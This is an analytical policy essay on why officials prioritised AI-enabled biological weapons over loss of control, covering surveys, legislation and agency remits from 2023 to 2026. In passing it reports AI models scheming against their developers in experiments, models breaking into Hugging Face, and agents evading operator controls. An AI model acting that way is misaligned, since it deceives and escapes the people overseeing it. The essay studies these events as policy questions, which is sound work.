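Governments are most likely to act when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so much depends on whether someone has a proposal ready and can link it to the current problem. Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list they are about to decide on.

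In the case of AI, political support for regulation rose before Amodei's warning. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and 504 a year later (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. The second survey ended before Amodei testified, so his warning cannot have caused the rise. By the summer of 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies but had not yet issued its order.

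Casagrande's test tubes and Anthropic's briefings then gave officials a specific problem to solve. The solution, DNA screening, had existed since long before the problem arose. Amodei did not connect screening to the problem in July, but Jeff Alstott of RAND did in September, about six weeks before Biden signed the order.

Loss of control had the same political moment and well-known people to describe the problem, but there had been no public incident outside a laboratory, and there was no proposal that agencies had already drafted or companies had already tried. The order did add self-replication to a list of safety tests that it was requesting anyway.

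Kingdon's account is more useful for identifying what was missing than for explaining a success, because after any success someone can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. *Looking through a policy window*, which applies the framework to 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, reports minimal attention to events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical problems. Before ChatGPT, then, officials had little practice in treating harm from AI as a problem to solve, whereas they had been working on the threat of biological attack since the 1990s.

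A period of political attention also doesn't determine which proposal governments adopt. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of a think tank, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "cracked open a brief window of attention" in 2026, but that policymakers were still worried about "the wrong risks".

### A human attacker, COVID-19 and existing agencies

A biological attack needs an attacker, and officials have dealt with such people before. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to make and use biological weapons. It failed, but according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, it completed many of the steps with fewer than two dozen technical members. It is easy to imagine the same cult getting help from a chatbot.

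Loss of control involves no human attacker. García Martínez, who briefs legislators for the British campaign group ControlAI, found that some people assume an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, which makes the danger harder to explain. But the presence of a human attacker cannot explain why biological weapons were treated differently from other kinds of misuse, which have human attackers too. Aum Shinrikyo's deadliest attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, used nerve gas, yet the executive order's interim list of tests included biological weapons and left out chemical ones.

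COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans by 2023, so officials already knew what a pandemic could do. That may have led them to take the warning about chatbots more seriously, though no published survey of officials appears to cover the question. Official concern about biological threats also predates COVID-19. CSIS points to the first Trump administration's 2018 biodefense strategy, which counted biological threats, including deliberate ones, among the most serious facing the country.

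The government also had agencies, laws and budgets for biological threats and nothing similar for loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) explains that older rules generally fit AI badly because arms control and export controls deal with distinct technologies and actors, while many AI risks arise from how capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact. But a pathogen designed with AI still ends up as a physical object, the kind of thing the older rules were written for.

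The agencies were less prepared than this suggests. In June 2025 the federation brought together more than 50 experts, with staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several participants complained that responsibility was fragmented and that the subject lacked champions. Existing institutions made it easier to act on biological weapons, but they don't explain why officials chose these over chemical and nuclear weapons, which had agencies too.

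### Showing the danger and having a remedy

Casagrande could illustrate his warning with objects he carried into a meeting in a box. A field experiment suggests that such vividness matters to legislators, though perhaps less than briefers hope. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly varied whether the message told a story about AI, gave expert information or only described the think tank, and recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

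*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the basic message, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. One story was about a man wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. None of the examples it describes was about biological weapons or loss of control, and clicks are weak evidence of how someone will vote. But the result makes it plausible that a warning with both an expert and a story would do well, and Casagrande's had both. Biosecurity groups also use stories. At the Munich Security Conference, NTI took senior leaders through a fictional catastrophe with simulated newscasts.

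Biological danger was much easier to dramatise than to measure. Participants in the federation's 2025 meeting said that variable data and the role of tacit knowledge made uplift hard to quantify. One of them noted that the research shaping policy that year was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. If officials had waited for good measurements, they would not have acted on biological risk in 2023.

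Advocates who worried about loss of control had less to show at the time. García Martínez recommends showing legislators a two-minute video of experiments by the evaluator Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their developers. Apollo published those experiments in December 2024, more than a year after Biden's order.

Legislators also want to know what to do next. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a parliamentarian interrupted an explanation of superintelligence to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Legislators could do something about biological risk. Participants in the federation's meeting thought the most actionable measures were those outside the AI model, such as DNA screening.

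A remedy had to be easy to adopt as well as concrete. Russell's kill switch for AI systems that break into other computers was at least as specific as DNA screening, and he proposed it to the same senators who heard Amodei. But no agency had drafted rules for it, and AI companies would have had to build it. Most DNA suppliers already screened their orders, so the government could ask the rest to do the same without asking much of AI companies. This explains the government's choice of measures well, but it explains less about why officials were alarmed, since neither Amodei's testimony nor Matheny's relied on screening.

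### Parties, messengers and strategy

Concern about biological weapons crosses party lines. CSIS notes that both Trump administrations promised to address biological threats, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, usually an opponent of AI regulation, has acknowledged that the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons deserves special attention. *How new issues become polarized*, based on case studies and a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, lists competing definitions of the problem and disagreement over policy tools among the things that can make a new issue partisan. Even if one party saw the problem as chatbots and the other saw it as careless laboratories, both could support DNA screening.

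Loss of control may be no more partisan than biological weapons. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026 and noticed little difference between the parties. Staff and members of parliament had told ControlAI at first that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 legislators had backed ControlAI's statement by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 in July. British officials have also taken up the subject. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

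These figures come from a campaign describing its own success, the legislators it briefed had agreed to a meeting, and signing a statement commits them to little. The figures are still evidence against the idea that politicians will avoid the topic of loss of control because it sounds like science fiction. But they don't show what American senators would have signed in 2023, before most of the evidence that ControlAI uses existed.

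Another common explanation is that the warnings about biological weapons came from credible people. This fits the biosecurity specialists better than the company heads, because the specialists had worked in government and officials could check their reputations. Peppin and colleagues trace the policy activity on AI and biology partly to media reports that featured the heads of companies and think tanks. But Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement and also told the Senate about biological weapons, so their fame cannot explain why the warning about biological weapons led to more action.

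Some advocates may have chosen biology deliberately. Amodei told the Senate that addressing nearer risks could serve as practice for more distant ones, and people worried about AI have argued over such tactics. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that policymakers who learn only that "ai+bioweapons=bad" may address that risk and leave more advanced AI alone. But these arguments are weak evidence that anyone coordinated the tactic. Bengio and Russell spoke mainly about loss of control at the same hearing as Amodei. Esvelt didn't need a strategic reason to talk about biology, since he had warned Congress in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT's release, that the barriers to making a biological weapon were falling.

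Officials with limited time may also have started with biological weapons because they were told that danger was nearer. Amodei's forecast for biology was short-term and specific, while Bengio's timetable for human-level AI was much vaguer. But a case of AI models escaping control became public before any large biological attack carried out with AI's help.

### What surveys can and cannot settle

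The survey closest to this question is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Between April and July 2026, it surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked in the US government. Asked to rank the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, 51 per cent automated disinformation, and 39 per cent the gradual handing over of human agency to AI systems.

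The same people's median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The figure is hard to interpret because "outside human control" could mean anything from a brief escape to a catastrophe. But it suggests that practitioners put misuse first for some reason other than thinking loss of control unlikely. They may find misuse more harmful, more familiar or easier to address.

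The survey is limited evidence about 2023 for three reasons. The question gave biological and cyber weapons as joint examples of misuse, so it is unclear which respondents had in mind. The researchers, funded by the Future of Life Institute, recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that people already interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. Views may also have changed a great deal in three years. The lead author says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that even that summer's incidents, which came to light after the survey closed, would have influenced the results.

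Studies of other officials are further from the question:

- Hatz and colleagues asked local officials what AI would do by 2050. Across both years, 83 per cent expected more surveillance and 69 per cent more misinformation. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control is among the key findings.
- The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, a far larger sample, but the results in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) are about how they use AI. For instance, 27 per cent said it informed their views on a topic.
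- A poll of congressional aides in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57 per cent wanted a combination of federal and state rules.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned federal officials to receive a warning about either biological weapons or loss of control and compared their responses. Researchers could use Schiff and Schiff's method to do this, inviting a random half of all legislators to a briefing on biological weapons and the other half to one on loss of control, then comparing attendance.

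There is more research on the public, and it suggests that officials were not following voters. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people, participants were more concerned about present harms, such as job losses and bias, than about future catastrophes, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for building public support on such everyday harms. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children stood out, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. If public worry had set the agenda in 2023, neither biological weapons nor loss of control would have been near the top.

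Pollsters also often combine dangers in a single question. In June 2026 the advocacy group AIPI (2026) asked voters about government tests of whether AI models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". The answers cannot show which danger mattered most to voters.

AI experts do not agree on a ranking either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds and asked them to choose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them, compared with 21.6 per cent for dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

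### How hacking overtook biology in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how this moved hacking to the top of the US agenda on AI. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and government agencies so they could repair their systems. Two months later it released Claude Fable to the public. Officials feared that users would bypass its safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. The company withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions.

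Comparing the three dangers helps to separate the explanations.

| | Biological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Agencies and laws in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warnings to Congress in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to COVID-19 | Yes | No | No |
| Remedy already in use in 2023 | DNA screening | Repairing software | None |
| Striking demonstration | Test tubes, 2023 | Claude Mythos, 2026 | Escape of OpenAI's models, 2026 |

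In 2023, hacking already had human attackers, agencies responsible for it and a remedy, and Matheny had warned senators about it. Yet it did not become officials' top concern until a model proved able to do serious damage. Those advantages may have helped officials respond in 2026, but they cannot explain the timing. The comparison also weakens the COVID-19 explanation, since hacking became the top concern without the memory of a comparable event, and it supports the idea that officials respond to a danger they can see. Testers can watch an attack succeed on a copy of a computer system, but nobody can safely complete a biological weapon to demonstrate the danger.

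However, demonstrations explain officials' attention in 2026 better than in 2023. Biological weapons gained attention in 2023 through a forecast and some test tubes shown as a prop, with no proof that the tubes could become a weapon. The number of people a pandemic might kill probably made officials willing to act on weaker evidence. A less flattering explanation for the test tubes' success is that officials respond to whatever is vivid, whether or not it proves much.

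A demonstration of loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages on conservative and liberal focus groups before and after the details became widely known. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, liberals found a message about warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in, and the groups no longer found future dangers implausible.

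Engagious also changed other parts of the script and doesn't report the number of participants, so the break-in may not explain the whole result. Events in Congress support the same conclusion. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described members of both parties proposing policies amid growing concern that developers were losing control of their models. The danger still had no human villain and no government agency dedicated to it, which suggests that neither is necessary for attention. But the models had broken into a company's computers, and the government already had laws and specialists to deal with break-ins of that kind.

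## Whether the focus on biology narrowed official understanding of AI risk

There is little evidence that the early focus on biological weapons kept officials from recognising other risks from AI. The main documents of 2023 named biological risks alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and everyday harms such as bias. Two government testing bodies narrowed their remits in 2025, and most laws and bills on advanced AI since then have left out everyday harms. But these changes came well over a year after the first warnings about biology, and other causes are more likely.

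### What official documents name

The table shows whether each of eleven documents mentions biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, or everyday harms such as biased decisions, lost privacy, fraud and unemployment. A "yes" means only that the text mentions the danger, which takes just a few words, so the table is better evidence of what officials had heard about than of what they cared about most.

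The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which mostly compares the powers the bills would create. "Unclear" means the comparison does not settle the point. The entry for the FRONTIER Act describes its July 2026 text, which the sponsor has since revised.

| Document | Date | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Everyday harms |
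|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as self-replication | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New remit of the UK AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not in the announcement | Crime, but not bias |
| Remit of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
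| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

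In July 2023, four days before Amodei's testimony, seven AI companies promised to examine five subjects when they tested new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists biological, chemical and radiological risks first, followed by hacking, the effects of connecting a model to tools or physical systems, the ability of models to copy themselves, and societal risks such as discrimination.

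The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out eight principles, four of them about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The principle on safety mentions biotechnology and cybersecurity but not loss of control, which comes up only in the more technical parts of the order. Two days later, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It warns of both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and expresses special concern about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

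The 2023 documents are the broadest in the table, which suggests that the warnings about biology did not immediately narrow officials' thinking. Early attention to biology could still have shaped a remit written in 2025, because a testing body tends to describe its job in terms of the tests it already has, and by then specialists had built many tests for biology.

The European and state texts do not show that the focus on biology narrowed official understanding of AI risk. The EU code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely,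 so the two state laws are not independent evidence of what legislators thought.

### Everyday harms

In Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, critics complained that concern about future catastrophe was displacing attention to problems AI was already causing. Deborah Raji listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy among those problems, and expected "fundamentally inappropriate" policies to result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian expected a trade-off because, he said, Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that people feel "we get one shot". Jeffrey Hiday of RAND replied that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk at the same time.

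Attention to catastrophic AI risks could make people worry less about present harms, leave legislatures less time to address them, or both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first possibility in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

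The experiments are much weaker evidence about Congress. A senator can worry about both biased hiring software and engineered viruses but have time for only one bill. Reading a few headlines also gives someone far less exposure to the message than a senator gets from a year of hearings and briefings.

However, Congress's actions do not fit the prediction well. All four senators who spoke at Amodei's hearing asked about an everyday harm, and only one asked about biological weapons. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 it did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

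The UK government dropped bias from the remit of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, when it turned the body into the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was leaving out.

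Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, answered part of this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were working on bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination (Kyle, 2025). The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The government therefore moved work on discrimination elsewhere but gave more attention to another present harm.

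In the United States the cause was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Lutnick was objecting to the previous administration's approach to AI, and he did not argue that biological weapons mattered more than bias. The emphasis on national security may have made the change easier, because it let officials keep a respectable list of dangers while dropping the rest.

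The laws on advanced AI exclude most everyday harms through their definitions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not qualify, because it would reject them one at a time and would not damage property.

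California's legislators knew about the everyday harms they were leaving out. A paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee discussed advanced models alongside software that makes decisions about individuals. It called the risks of decision software "concrete, common" and the risks of advanced models "speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. Legislators may still have put off dealing with the everyday harms. Counting the hours that committees spent on each subject would test this better than reading definitions.

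Some people who worry about catastrophe have also wanted bias on the agenda. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's existence, one researcher welcomed the declaration's mention of fairness, bias and privacy because these issues affect many people who are already vulnerable.

### Military uses of AI

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the focus on CBRN weapons has hidden the dangers of AI that armed forces already use for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Errors in these uses can kill civilians even when no terrorist or laboratory is involved.

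Khlaaf and colleagues argue that officials who think of a dangerous model as one that helps someone build a weapon choose remedies to match, such as reporting rules for the largest models or limits on who can download them. In their view, those remedies miss smaller models that have learned personal data from the internet, which an enemy could use to find and track people. They also argue that armed forces that adopt commercial models acquire those models' weaknesses. For example, someone might tamper with the public data from which a model learns. They conclude that governments may need to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial models.

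The documents in the table partly support the view that the focus on biology narrowed official understanding of AI risk, since none of them covers the danger from a government's own military use of AI. But governments had mostly left that subject to other rules. The Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, before Matheny's Senate testimony. President Biden's order left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which appeared in October 2024. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have long kept civilian and military rules apart, so the documents would probably have omitted military use even if nobody had raised biological weapons.

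Khlaaf and colleagues' case is stronger for models that fall under both sets of rules. A company may test its chatbot thoroughly for help with pathogens and then sell it to a defence ministry, but those tests will not have covered whether it can tell a barracks from a school. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised the same worry when the British institute announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Khlaaf and Myers West worked at AI Now, so the statement repeats their argument and does not independently support it.

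*Mind the Gap* establishes that policy debate was lopsided. Showing that talk of CBRN weapons caused the neglect of military chatbots is harder, because it would require evidence that officials considered regulating them but set the idea aside to work on biology.

### Misuse and loss of control

The best evidence that the focus on misuse drew attention away from loss of control comes from US federal texts of 2024 and 2025. NIST's draft guidance of July 2024 was about managing misuse. That December, five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review advanced models. The bill would have focused on CBRN and cyber threats, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Romney and Maggie Hassan, another of the five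 senators, had heard Alstott's testimony on AI and pandemics the year before.

The center called this "groundbreaking bipartisan legislation", although it had named existential risk as the highlight of Amodei's hearing. Its praise suggests that some campaigners who worried about loss of control were content for Congress to start with misuse.

In June 2025 Lutnick told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He mentioned hidden malicious behaviour only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration, which calls AI "super intelligence", renamed the centre CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new term but lists the same three risks, although OpenAI's models had by then publicly demonstrated loss of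 control.

Britain's change was smaller than it looked. The institute's original aims covered the risks of chemical or biological weapons and of loss of control, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention loss of control. Kyle addressed it in his letter ten days later, where he cited Bengio's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and wrote that the country must not ignore them. That July the institute started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

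Kyle, the minister, left the danger out of the press release but included it in a letter to Parliament. He may have thought that voters would understand terrorists and fraudsters more easily, or someone may have pointed out the omission. Either way, the press release was a poor guide to the institute's work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* now describes the mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI" and does not single out any of them.

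Outside the testing bodies, officials were paying more attention to loss of control before 2026. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes an expert report for California's governor which found that the evidence about both CBRN weapons and loss of control had grown since March 2025. SB 53, which became law that September, treats a model's evasion of its developer's control as a route to catastrophe, alongside help with CBRN weapons.

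The same month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill listed dangers including loss of control, "scheming behavior" by AI systems, and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. This was a much wider scope than Amodei had urged two years earlier, when he asked Congress to concentrate on biology at a hearing the two senators led. Blumenthal had raised both biological weapons and loss of control in 2023, so hearing about biological weapons did not stop him from pursuing loss of control.

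Misuse therefore did displace loss of control in some federal texts for a year or two, but it is less clear that biology was responsible. Cyberattack appears wherever biology does, so a general preference for familiar security threats would explain the texts just as well. The word "demonstrable" suggests that loss of control also received less attention because, until 2026, the public evidence for it came almost entirely from laboratory experiments.

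### Whether biology opened the door

Amodei's idea of using nearer risks as practice implies that the focus on biology would broaden official understanding of AI risk. He told the Senate that the ideal policy would provide "a framework for addressing as many other risks as possible", and mentioned that non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center were already trying to develop tests of whether AI systems could escape control. If he was right, the institutions, legal duties and methods that governments created for biological risks should later have been applied to loss of control.

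Government institutions also worked on AI risks outside biology. In October 2026 CAISSI joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in writing guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. A 2026 bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISSI to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A testing taskforce from several departments, which CAISSI inherited from the Biden years, had also expanded by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

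But governments also built these bodies to address other risks. The British institute's aims included loss of control from the start, and the reporting duty in Biden's order covered self-replication as well as biological weapons from its first day. Governments took up these other risks alongside biology more than because of it.

The focus on biology may have done more to preserve the government's ability to take up other AI risks. President Trump ended the reporting duty but kept the testing centre, with a remit limited to security threats. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the decision reflected bipartisan support for the centre's core mission. A centre that worked mainly on bias or on hypothetical rogue AI would have been an easier target for an administration that disliked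 both regulation and talk of AI safety. If so, the narrow remit of 2025 preserved an organisation that could take up loss of control a year later. Nobody has published the administration's deliberations, so this is an inference from what it kept and dropped.

Legal definitions now group biological weapons with other dangers. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, whether from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Politico observed that the bill's wording mirrors California's laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

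Evaluation methods have carried over least from biology to other AI risks. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that a proposed federal framework relied on measurements that did not exist. It argued that there were no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber or CBRN capability. Three years of work on biology had produced many tests but no common standard, so there was little method to apply to other risks.

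The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, also draws more on computer security than on biology. It builds explicitly on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting which systems an agent can reach, blocking ways for it to copy itself, and preparing a way to shut it down quickly.

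### What widened official concern in 2026

Federal bills addressed loss of control before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its plan to override state laws for three years.

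The same two sponsors followed with the FRONTIER Act. Its text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too soon for the disclosure to have shaped it much. On 23 July the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced a bill to help AI companies share information about threats, and a software trade association that supported the bill listed cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks together. The alarm over Claude Mythos that spring probably had some influence on these drafts. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research.

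The break-in had a clearer effect on how urgently politicians treated the danger. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The same month, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His request followed alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

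The October guidance also gave the executive branch an official term for the danger, "control incident". It defines this as an incident in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits or oversight set by their operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a hacker tricks an agent into stealing files, the hacker counts as the cause. The guidance also defines near-misses, in which an agent almost breaches its limits or oversight.

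With biology, officials had always asked who the attacker was, but an incident under the new definition has no attacker. It also differs from an ordinary security breach because the AI system is the source of the incident, not its target. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery it was told to leave alone has caused a control incident even if it has not hacked into anything.

By December, the bills went well beyond testing for misuse. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation in November (Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their SAFE AI Act followed about two weeks later as a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government require companies to keep humans meaningfully in charge and to limit how fast their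 models' abilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Liability for unintended actions looks like a response to the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was another company. But other events in the same months could also have prompted it, including further hacking incidents, the employees' statement and an election campaign in which AI was an issue. Comparing drafts of the same bill from before and after 21 July could help isolate the effect of the break-in. Judging from the published texts, the break-in seems to have made politicians more willing to act on a danger that legislative staff had already written down.

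None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Readiness for the July break-in

The American law most relevant to the break-in was SB 53, which had been in force since January. It requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries have been reported at Hugging Face. Another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might have applied, depending on what the agents did. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the federal duty to report tests of self-replication had ended when Biden's order was revoked.

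The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring any injuries. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it does no damage, and such a rule would have applied in July.

The condition about injuries may be one case where thinking about weapons delayed readiness. Deaths are a natural measure of a biological attack but a poor early warning of loss of control, because a model that escapes may at first only use someone else's computers. However, legislators could also have added the condition to spare companies paperwork, and SB 53 applies a similar condition to the theft of models.

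Safeguards against misuse were little help either. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens relies on recognising a user's dangerous request, and a control incident involves no such request. Containing a model means stopping it from reaching outsiders, which is a different task from preventing theft. The two overlap in places, such as monitoring what leaves a company's computers, so a developer that had tightened its security because of biology was probably somewhat better placed.

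Whether biology took money or staff that would otherwise have gone to work on loss of control is a separate question, but funding was small for every AI risk. CAISI, the American centre that tests AI systems, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) treated the limits of testing as a general weakness in how the United States governs AI.

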